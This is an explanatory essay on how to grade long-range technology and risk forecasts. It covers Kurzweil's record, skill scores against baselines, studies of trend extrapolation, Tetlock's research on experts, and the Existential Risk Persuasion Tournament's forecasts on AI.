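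Kurzweil may be right for partly the wrong reasons. Rennie reports that Kurzweil expected researchers to build such an AI after reverse engineering the human brain. Today's language models instead learned from huge amounts of text. Luu thinks that a strict grader should fail a prediction whose stated mechanism was wrong, even if the event happened. A forecaster who got the mechanism wrong has given less reason to trust the next forecast, though failing the prediction seems harsh when it has the form "X by 2029", which either comes true or doesn't. Kurzweil's broader argument, that cheaper computing would make such machines possible, has held up better than his account of how people would build them.

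### Graders and averages

Forecasters often grade themselves generously. In the blog post *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist reports scoring his own team's forecasts from the 1990s as 66 percent correct and 22 percent essentially correct, for a total of 88 percent, slightly above Kurzweil's 86 percent. Luu mentions a futurist who gave himself 5 out of 10, while most commenters on a programmers' forum gave him 0 or 1. There are exceptions, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who thought readers of Luu's review of Yegge's predictions had been too generous.

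Outsiders don't agree with one another either. Armstrong's nine volunteers, recruited through LessWrong and a futurology forum on Reddit, rated 42 percent of the statements true or weakly true, against 30 percent for the Youtopia group. The two groups graded almost exactly the same statements, so the choice of predictions can't explain the gap. Different instructions may have caused it. Armstrong told the nine to judge each statement on its own, but the Youtopia volunteers didn't get this advice and may have marked down a true statement because the one next to it was false. The groups were also small. The nine supplied about three ratings per statement, and most of the Youtopia verdicts were one person's opinion.

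The 2020 grading was much larger, with 3,078 ratings, or about 29 per prediction, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Armstrong measured agreement by the standard deviation of the ratings for each prediction, which is 0 if everyone gives the same grade and 2 if half say "true" and half say "false". The average was 0.97, so a typical rating was about one step away from the average for that prediction. The volunteers agreed perfectly on only five predictions, all of which they rated false. These were about virtual reality and lifelike phone calls, and one claimed that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. The volunteers disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue", a phrase that graders can interpret differently.

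Twelve percent of the ratings were "true" and 52 percent were "false". Karnofsky, who called Kurzweil's record something between "mediocre" and "fine", relied on totals like these. Luu objected that these are percentages of ratings, not of predictions. If we average the ratings for each prediction and round to the nearest grade, only 3 of the 105 predictions, or about 3 percent, are "true".

To see why the methods differ, suppose ten people grade a prediction, and eight say "true" (1) and two say "false" (5). Pooling the ratings counts eight votes for "true" and two for "false". Averaging them gives (8 × 1 + 2 × 5) ÷ 10 = 1.8, which rounds to 2, so the prediction counts only as "weakly true".

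Averaging moves disputed predictions towards the middle of the scale, so it reduces the share of clear failures as well as clear successes. Under Luu's method, 32 predictions (30 percent) count as "false", even though 52 percent of the ratings were "false". Quoting only the fall in clear successes from 12 to 3 percent therefore makes Kurzweil look worse than the averages do.

Luu also called the pooled figure nonsensical, because volunteers could skip predictions. Skipping the harder ones seems to have had little effect on the figure, since 24 of the 34 volunteers graded all 105 predictions, supplying 2,520 of the 3,078 ratings. Armstrong reported that removing the four people who had left gaps made no difference to two significant figures. The pooled figure is therefore roughly the chance that a randomly chosen volunteer would call a randomly chosen prediction true, not the share of predictions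 that came true. A figure of 12 percent could mean that everyone accepted the same dozen or so predictions, or that about one volunteer in eight accepted each of the 105. The figure can still be used to compare sets that similar people graded on the same scale, and the drop from 27 percent "true" for 2009 to 12 percent for 2019 suggests that Kurzweil did worse over the longer horizon.

Kurzweil's admirers sometimes say that a low score is respectable for such bold predictions. Luu replies that this follows only if the successes were bold too. Most of the successes he found were safe, such as the prediction that there would be no global economic collapse. In the 2020 grading, the prediction with the best average was that the "human underclass" would still be an issue. The runner-up, which was more impressive for 1999, was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption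 while databases stored practically every move they made.

### What the better predictors had in common

Luu wanted to know which prediction methods work, so he began with everyone on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Many had written too vaguely to score, or about dates still far in the future. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent for roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997). Patrick Dixon did best, with 10 percent for *Futurewise* (1998). Since nobody on the list had done well, Luu added some people he remembered as good predictors. Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 for predictions he made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years, and would have scored 7 or 8 if Luu had given credit for getting the direction of change right. Internal memos by Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s had too few dates to score, but Luu thought they were about as accurate as Yegge's predictions and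 more ambitious.

Luu concluded that the better predictors knew their subject in detail, while the others applied one or two big ideas to everything. Dixon, for example, was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but inferred that homes would have many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread, and thinking about how the two technologies competed might have shown him that few people would want ten landlines. Microsoft's executives, by contrast, understood how programs depended on each other, so they foresaw that the web browser could become a platform for other software and threaten Windows.

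The better predictors also studied their mistakes. Microsoft's leaders criticised themselves for not foreseeing that incompatibility with older software would make some of their major products fail. According to Luu, Kurzweil has kept predicting by extending exponential trends while most of his checkable predictions failed.

Some of Luu's own examples complicate this account. Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists and still scored 3 percent, so access to experts is evidently not enough. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Bill Gates, presumably knew the software business as well as anyone, but said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would gain significant market share.

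A more basic weakness of the comparison, which Luu admits, is that he picked the good predictors from memory. He doubts this explains Yegge's score, because Yegge stayed accurate after Luu noticed him. But Yegge was also writing about his own industry, over a shorter period than most of the futurists. Nine predictions are also too few to distinguish a true hit rate of 50 percent from one of 30 or 70. A better test would include every programmer who published dated predictions in 2004, sorted by how well they knew the subject.

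### A grading protocol

Graders should set their rules in advance, just as they do the sample. The rules should specify where one prediction ends and the next begins, what "common" and "most" mean as percentages, and whether every part of a prediction joined by "and" has to be true. Trying the rules out on ten or so predictions that won't count towards the score will expose most of the gaps.

Several people should then grade every prediction separately and in random order. They should not include the forecaster or all come from the same online forum. A commenter on Armstrong's 2020 instructions advised him to look for volunteers who had read the scale backwards, which is easy to do when 1 means true. These volunteers will stand out on predictions where everyone else agrees. Another check is to give some graders the opposite of each statement. If one group accepts that wearable computers are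 common and the other accepts that they are not, the definition of "common" needs to be more precise.

The report should give the spread of grades for each prediction as well as the overall score. The share of predictions that most graders called true is easier to interpret than a pooled percentage, and it is less sensitive to a few dissenters than an average is.

Predictions that come true late need their own category, which records how many years late they were. Kurzweil's supercomputer prediction would then be graded "right, three years late", and readers could decide how much the delay mattered. Rodney Brooks words his predictions so that they are easy to grade. In *predictions scorecard*, he wrote each prediction on 1 January 2018 as "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050. He colours them in as events decide them. A prediction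 with both an earliest and a latest date can fail in either direction, so he gets no credit if the event happens before the earliest date.

Finally, the graders should publish the exact statements, each grader's marks and the reasons for them. Luu could recalculate the results for 2019 only because Armstrong had put all the ratings online, and others can use the same file to check Luu's calculations.

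## Comparing the result with what a simple method would have scored

Even a fair grading only tells a reader how many predictions came true, and that depends as much on how hard the predictions were as on how good the forecaster was. To measure skill, graders have to work out how well a simple method would have done on the same predictions. They can do this with the skill score:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

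A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 cities a 90 percent chance of growing over the next ten years, and 90 grow. If nine cities in ten also grew in the previous decade, a baseline that repeats the past would have given the same probabilities. Now suppose another forecaster picks 100 laboratory inventions and gives each a 40 percent chance of reaching the market within ten years, and 40 do. In the past, only one such invention in twenty reached the market in that time, so the baseline gives each a 5 percent chance.

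| | Cities | Inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that came true | 90% | 40% |
| Forecaster's Brier score | 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 | 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24 |
| Baseline's Brier score | 0.09 | 0.4 × 0.95² + 0.6 × 0.05² = 0.363 |
| Skill score | 0 | 0.34 |

The city forecaster showed no skill despite a hit rate of 90 percent, while the inventions forecaster beat the baseline by about a third with a hit rate of only 40 percent. Brier scores alone would have made the city forecaster look better. Open Philanthropy similarly notes that real forecasters who predict sports or the weather may get better Brier scores than those who predict new social movements simply because they have more data.

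The skill score's usefulness depends on the baseline, though. If the inventions forecaster copied a trade magazine's annual list of promising inventions, of which 35 percent usually succeed, the fair baseline is 35 percent and the skill score falls to about 0.01.

### The hundred innovations of Kahn and Wiener

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list independently. They used a five-point scale:

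1. "Bingo", a remarkable prediction that came true
2. "Okay", a good prediction that came true
3. "Not Yet"
4. "Oops", just wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent met that standard. The rule is stricter than it looks because an unremarkable forecast fails if even one grader dissents. If seven graders say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet", the average is 2.125. A remarkable forecast can survive one dissenter because some of the other graders will give it a 1.

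The panel gave its best grades to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to the home, and many uses for lasers, and its worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, compared with less than half in the other fields. Albright suggests this was because computing and communication equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. If he is right, anyone who extended the same trends could have made many of the same forecasts, and Kahn and Wiener may not have shown the most skill in the field where they had the best hit rate. We can't check this because nobody asked other experts in 1967 what they expected.

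Kahn and Wiener gave some indication of their confidence. They wrote that for each innovation one could find responsible people who thought it very likely by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) considers two readings of this statement. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90 to 95 percent of the list to come true, or they may have thought nearly every item had a good chance, perhaps 65 to 90 percent.

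Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because of a shorter list later in the book. Kahn and Wiener called its 25 items "less likely" and described them as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Those odds, from 1:5 to 5:1, correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 percent, so they presumably gave each of the hundred "very likely" innovations a probability above 83 percent. Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

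A forecaster who gives every item on a list a 90 percent chance and sees 45 percent come true has a Brier score of 0.45. Saying 50 percent every time would score 0.25, so the forecaster's skill score relative to that baseline is −0.8. Even if Kahn and Wiener meant only 65 percent, their Brier score would be 0.29 and their skill score would still be slightly negative.

Karnofsky drew a more optimistic lesson from the same result. He sees a pattern of people getting 40 to 50 percent of their interesting predictions right while presenting them with far too much confidence, and he thinks overconfidence is separate from the ability to foresee things. This is reasonable, since a reader can correct for overconfidence. But a 45 percent probability for every forecast on the list would have been far too low for computing and too high for the rest taken together.

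### Larger collections of institutional forecasts

One book can't show whether forecasters generally do better over ten years than over thirty, or with one method than with another. In 2011 a consultancy working for the US Department of Defense graded 300 technology forecasts. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) report the results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

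*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that, by this rule, about 38 percent of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years but only 14 percent at longer ones. The success rate fell even though the rule allows more time for longer forecasts, with six years either way for a twenty-year forecast and a year and a half for a five-year one. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only the horizon and the method made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all.

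Carie Mullins, one of the paper's co-authors, led a follow-up study that Open Philanthropy paid for. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers 761 usable forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, taken from 16 documents on technology, population, the economy, energy and the environment. The researchers determined the outcomes of 435 of them, of which 35 percent were successful under the same 30 percent rule. The table gives the results for the five methods with more than ten forecasts each, after Mullins removed 12 failed forecasts as outliers.

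| Method | Forecasts | Happened within the allowed time | Happened at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Judging a trend without numbers | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% | 33% |

The experts were worst at predicting whether something would happen, the opposite of what Fye and colleagues found. But almost all the expert forecasts came from one document, RAND's Delphi study of 1964, so the table doesn't show whether the weakness lies in asking experts or in that study. Some of its forecasts were odd. One was that the military would have light, rocket-type personal weapons by 1984, although soldiers were already using the bazooka in 1942. The predicted events that did happen came about six years earlier than forecast on average, so these experts weren't simply too optimistic.

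The two studies also differ on how accuracy changes with the horizon. Mullins found success rates of 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond that. Because the allowed error grows with the horizon, a constant success rate doesn't mean that people can date an event thirty years away as precisely as one ten years away. But this rule doesn't explain the difference between the studies, because Fye and colleagues used it too and saw a steep fall. Mullins included many population forecasts, which may be easier over long periods, but the technology forecasts succeeded 37 percent of the time. The most likely explanation is that the results depend heavily on which documents the researchers used, in which case we can't learn much from either study about how quickly accuracy declines.

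Mullins compared the results with random guessing, which succeeds 21 percent of the time. If we treat every forecast as a certainty, the Brier score is the share of forecasts that failed. With outliers removed, the forecasters failed 64 percent of the time and the random guesser 79 percent, which gives a skill score of 1 − 0.64/0.79, or 0.19.

That is better than nothing, but the baseline is poor. It spreads the guesses over the next 36 years and assumes that every event will happen within 59 years, which is too generous to the guesser when some events never happen. It is also much too easy to beat where a trend exists. For example, anyone with a population table could estimate when the world would reach 6 billion people better than by picking a random year. Muehlhauser found the random baselines in both studies unconvincing.

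Mullins also claims that every method did better than guessing, but the report's test doesn't show this. It was a test of whether each method scored significantly below the random guesser's 21 percent. The experts scored 17 percent, and with only 58 forecasts the gap could have been due to chance, so they might have been as good as a random guesser.

### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti reached a much more favorable conclusion. They took 81 predictions about land warfare in 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army graded the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, communications, computing and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles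 and protection averaged 0.65. This resembles Albright's finding about computers, though Kott and Perconti say the reasons for the gap are far from obvious.

The graders were generous about what counted as true. A technology only had to exist somewhere in the developed world by 2020 as a tested prototype, a product for sale or an experimental system in use. Kott and Perconti had a good reason for this. They wanted to grade predictions about technology rather than politics, and armies often don't buy a weapon until a war makes it necessary. But the resulting score measures how well forecasters judged what was possible more than how well they predicted what armies would use.

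Kott and Perconti also rewrote the predictions. If a forecaster had said that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in research, they changed this to say that it would be available. The forecasters therefore got full credit or full blame for claims they had hedged.

Some of the predictions were also easy. A 1996 report predicted a stealthy cruise missile, but the US Air Force had introduced one by the early 1990s, so someone who predicted "no change" would have been right. Others contradicted each other. The novel had an electromagnetic gun firing from an aircraft, while another writer said no ground or air vehicle would have one, so one of them was almost bound to be right. A baseline would have exposed both problems, but Kott and Perconti did not use one.

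For comparison, they cite a 1981 exercise on mental health care, in which forecasters said that nine developments would happen by 2011 and nine would not. They were right about 13 of the 18, or 72 percent. This is close to the 76 percent, but the baseline is clearer here. Tossing a coin would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about once in twenty attempts. The forecasters probably had some skill, but 18 predictions are too few to say how much.

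### Why the percentages don't form a ranking

Kott and Perconti's result measures something different from the 14 percent in Fye and colleagues, although Kott and Perconti describe theirs as far higher. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that robot scouts would exist by 2020, and they appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as correct because the scouts existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues, who allow an error of only seven and a half years either way, would count it as a failure because the scouts came fifteen years early.

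Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, judged predictions by market size, mostly using 2015 figures. Between 2001 and 2005, MIT's magazine *Technology Review* picked 40 technologies that it expected to have a profound impact on the economy and everyday life. Seven were too vague to check, and only 4 of the other 33 met Funk's threshold of more than $10 billion in annual sales. With a threshold of $1 billion, 12 would have met it.

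The result also depends on when the picks are checked. Natural language processing, one of the magazine's picks for 2001, fell short with sales between $1 billion and $5 billion, but the field produced today's chatbots.

| Study | What the researchers graded | Horizon | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations from one book | 33 years | Average grade of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
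| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts | 11 years or more | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts on many subjects | 10 years or more | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | About 20 to 30 years | Exists somewhere by 2020 | 76% |
| Funk | 33 magazine picks | About 10 to 14 years | Sales above $10 billion | 12% |

The same book can get different scores. Mullins graded 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* and found 12 successful, or 37.5 percent, while Albright gave the book's listed innovations a score of 45 percent.

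Grading by date also favors forecasts about things that change quickly. If a population grows by 1 percent a year, a forecast that is 10 percent too high will be about ten years early. If the speed of a computer doubles every two years, a forecast that is 100 percent too high will be only two years early. If both were twenty-year forecasts, the population forecast would fail the 30 percent rule and the computer forecast would pass, although the population forecast was much closer to the true number.

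The hit rates also leave out technologies the forecasters failed to predict. Funk found eight technologies that *Technology Review* never picked and that had sales above $10 billion by 2015, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion. Kott and Perconti say that missing a technology is just as serious as wrongly predicting one, but they didn't look for technologies their forecasters had missed.

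### Extending the trend

A random guess is too weak a baseline for most technology forecasts. When a technology's cost has been recorded for a number of years, a better baseline is that the cost will keep changing at the same rate. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested several versions of this idea on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They backtested each version by fitting a formula to the costs up to a given year, comparing its forecasts with the later costs, and repeating this for each year in the data.

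Nagy and colleagues tried six formulas. Under Moore's law, in its general form, the cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which an engineer proposed in 1936 for aeroplanes, it falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units made doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. This problem, called overfitting, is a good reason to distrust a complicated model when the only evidence for it is that it fits past data.

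The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. If total production doubles every five years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost also falls by 20 percent every five years, and nobody can tell which law explains the fall. Accuracy also differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, with beer and aluminium among the easiest to forecast.

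To use extrapolation as a baseline, we need to know how wrong it is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out by treating the natural logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift. The logarithm turns equal percentage changes in cost into equal steps. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock whose typical size (its standard deviation) is K.

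The shocks in this model are permanent. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels 20 percent more expensive one year, the forecast price falls from that new level instead of returning to the old trend. Errors therefore build up over time.

To forecast T years ahead, take the average yearly change over the past m years, multiply it by T, and add the result to the logarithm of today's cost. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons:

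- The next T years will bring T new shocks. Each has a variance of K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, which gives K² × T.
- The past m years had shocks as well, so the average change over those years differs somewhat from the true drift. The variance of this average is K²/m. The forecast repeats the same mistake in each of the T years, which multiplies the error by T and its variance by T², giving K² × T²/m.

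Together these give the approximate variance of the forecast error:

Variance = K² × (T + T²/m)

The second term is larger than the first whenever T is larger than m. So when someone forecasts further ahead than their data go back, their main problem is uncertainty about the trend.

Take an invented technology whose cost has been falling by about 10 percent a year for ten years, with K = 0.15. To forecast its cost in 20 years:

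1. The logarithm falls by 0.10 a year, or 2.0 in total. The central forecast is therefore e^−2.0, or about 14 percent of today's cost.
2. The variance is 0.15² × (20 + 20²/10) = 0.0225 × 60 = 1.35, so the standard deviation is 1.16.
3. A 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, or 2.28 on the logarithmic scale. This means dividing and multiplying the central forecast by about 9.8.
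4. The range runs from about 1 percent to about 130 percent of today's cost.

After ten years of steady progress, we can't quite rule out that the technology will cost more in 20 years than it does now. With 40 years of data showing the same trend, the range would be 3 to 68 percent. It would be somewhat wider if we also had to estimate K from the same data.

Despite its wide range, the baseline implies about an 87 percent chance that the cost will at least halve within 20 years, so a company that correctly predicts a halving deserves little credit for foresight. The baseline also implies about a 40 percent chance of a 90 percent fall, so someone who is nearly certain of such a fall needs evidence beyond the trend.

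Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, making about 6,400 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large because the shocks aren't independent, and an unusually good year tends to follow another good one. If we double the variance in the invented example, the range widens to between about 0.5 and 340 percent of today's cost, and the chance of the cost falling by at least half drops to 79 percent.

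### When trends mislead

The formula was tested only on technologies that had improved. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant fall in cost over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose cost had roughly doubled or tripled. This was sensible for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known that nuclear power would be an exception. Someone who picks a technology today because its recent trend looks good faces the same uncertainty, so the true range of future costs is probably wider than the formula gives.

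Experts did no better with nuclear power. For several decades their forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three, according to Farmer and Lafond. (Experts in Tetlock's tournaments on politics and economics also failed to beat simple statistical rules.)

The data have other limits. Many of the series cover chemicals and stop in the early 1970s, and few are long enough to test a forecast 20 years ahead. Costs can be a poor measure of progress. The price of a television set, for example, reflects little of the improvement in picture quality.

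A trend may break because its cause goes away. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that Moore's law, which was originally about the number of transistors on a chip, was so successful that the semiconductor industry wrote it into its official plans. Companies then worked to keep up with the schedule. This probably made the trend more reliable, but only for as long as keeping up was physically possible and worth the money.

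Costs can also fall faster than the trend. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of data to forecast the price of solar modules, which was 82 cents per watt in 2013. For 2024, their full formula gives a central forecast of about 27 cents in 2013 dollars, with a 95 percent range from 6 cents to about $1.24. By the end of that year, Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around 10 cents, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 dollars. Buyers in many countries paid more, but the cheapest modules were near the bottom of the range.

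The costs of other energy technologies have also tended to fall faster than forecast. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts with the actual costs of six energy technologies. Experts' forecasts and those based on Moore's and Wright's laws all tended to predict slower declines than occurred. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, however, progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than the trend. A forecaster therefore can't improve on extrapolation by always expecting a little more progress, or always a little less.

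The same review reports a success for Moore's law. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and all the counts for the next four years fell within the range they predicted. This was a fairly easy test, since they used 44 years of data to forecast only four years ahead.

Checking a Moore's law forecast against Wright's law doesn't help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when a Moore's law forecast is too high, the Wright's law forecast usually is too, by a similar amount. So if the two forecasts agree about a technology's cost in 2045, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

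Some of the most important predictions can't be compared with this baseline because nobody has a series to extend. No one has a yearly record of how close the world is to AGI, for example. People instead extend series such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, but these are only a few years long, which makes T²/m large. Even with a good series, forecasters would still have to decide what level counts as AGI.

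When there is no data series to extrapolate, the best simple method is usually a base rate from similar predictions. Kahn and Wiener thought their hundred innovations very likely, and fewer than half arrived within 33 years. Their list may not closely resemble a modern one, but anyone who gives each item on a similar list a 90 percent chance should be able to explain why they expect a higher success rate.

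## Judging long-range forecasters by their short-range accuracy

Graders can compare a forecast with a baseline only after the outcome is known. Someone who has to decide now how much to prepare for AI in 2050 can't wait until then to find out which forecasters were right. People therefore trust forecasters who scored well on questions that resolved within a year or two. This is why surveys of AI timelines often include superforecasters, who earned the title on questions that mostly closed within a year.

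Judging long-range forecasters by their short-range accuracy assumes that forecasting one year ahead takes much the same ability as forecasting thirty years ahead. This may be true. Rethink Priorities mentions some evidence that people who forecast well on one topic tend to do well on others, and forecasters can look up base rates and doubt their first guesses at any horizon. But a forecaster can also score well over six months by following the news closely and remembering that most things don't change, and neither habit helps much in forecasting what will happen by 2050.

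### How far ahead Tetlock's experts could see

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known study of experts' accuracy. Starting in the 1980s, Tetlock asked 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics to estimate the probabilities of possible events, mostly one to five years ahead. He collected more than 80,000 estimates. The experts struggled to forecast events in their own fields more accurately than experts from other fields did. They also struggled to beat base rates when forecasting economic indicators and changes of leader or policy.

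The experts' accuracy fell as the horizon grew. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that it had declined towards chance by about five years. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues point out that the earlier work presented no data on whether longer forecasts are futile. The rate of decline depended on the region, the moment in history and what the experts were forecasting.

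Tetlock found that how experts thought mattered more than what they knew. He used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's labels for two kinds of thinkers: "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily admit doubt. The foxes were more accurate, and the most extreme hedgehogs did worst when making longer-range forecasts in their own specialties. Perhaps their knowledge mainly helped them build a more convincing story. This fits Luu's impression of the futurists who applied one or two big ideas to everything.

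AI may be an exception. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) suggests that starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly, usually the winning strategy, may work less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as developers use more computing power and data. If that is right, a reader can't identify good AI forecasters just by looking for "foxes", who draw on many ideas rather than one big one.

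Muehlhauser examined whether superforecasters' accuracy would hold up better over longer periods. He wrote that extending the results of their early tournaments was at least compatible with accuracy declining "fairly slowly". The conclusion is weak, as he seems to recognise, because it extrapolates from months to years.

### Twenty-five years later

Tetlock had also asked a few questions that would take 25 years to settle. Thirteen people answered them in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters "a sporting chance", and left out trivial cases such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear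 bomb. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

The table gives their average Brier scores. The baseline assigns every question a probability equal to the share of events that happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the baseline is fairly hard to beat.

| Subject | Years ahead | Share that happened | Baseline | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
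| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All the scores get worse with time, but so does the baseline, because more happens in 25 years than in five. Skill scores correct for this. The nuclear specialists had a skill score of about 0.67 at ten years and 0.5 at 25, against 0.33 and 0.2 for the others. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and everyone's skill score fell from about 0.36 at ten years to 0.12 at 25. The economists David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt have asked how fast forecasting skill decays as the horizon lengthens. On these figures, the rate depends on the subject.

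The specialists also gave sensible probabilities, rather than high ones for every country. Over 25 years, they gave an average of 72 percent to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9 percent to those that didn't. The non-specialists' averages were 52 and 13 percent.

That is more long-range skill than many sceptics thought possible, but it rests on very little data. Only three countries changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and India and Pakistan carried out their tests within weeks of each other. The 1988 group had four nuclear specialists and the 1997 group had 11. The statistical test behind the specialists' advantage treats a country's 5-, 10- and 25-year results as independent evidence, though they overlap, so it probably overstates how sure we can be.

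The overlap between horizons also weakens the evidence that short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy. The nuclear specialists were ahead at both ten and 25 years, but a 1997 forecaster who expected Pakistan to test a bomb soon got credit at all three horizons, since a test in 1998 also falls within ten years and within 25. A better check would count only the events that happened after the shorter deadline, and the nuclear list had hardly any.

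Even a good short-range record may not help much with a long-range question. In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. Specialists in nuclear proliferation put it at 5 percent within ten years and the others at 13 percent, so the specialists scored better when it didn't happen. For the next hundred years, however, the two groups' averages were 40 and 42 percent, so a reader who trusted only the specialists would get almost the same number for 2097. If someone had used nuclear weapons in combat before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73.

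### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to connect short-range and long-range forecasts began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. Some questions would resolve by 2024 and others in 2030, 2050 or 2100, so researchers could eventually check whether the same people did well at each horizon. Participants explained their forecasts to one another and could earn money for persuading others.

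The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The two groups disagreed most about AI. According to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten most of what they had read.

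Waiting until 2100 would hardly settle this disagreement, because nobody could score the forecasts if humanity went extinct, and both would score almost perfectly if it survived. A forecast of 1 percent extinction would then get a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 6 percent would get 0.0036, where 0 is perfect.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports the probabilities that participants had given to four AI results that came about:

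| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results weren't independent, because faster progress in AI makes all of them more likely. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, which overstates their error. It is fairer to say that they made one large mistake about the speed of progress than four separate mistakes. The experts made a smaller version of the same mistake.

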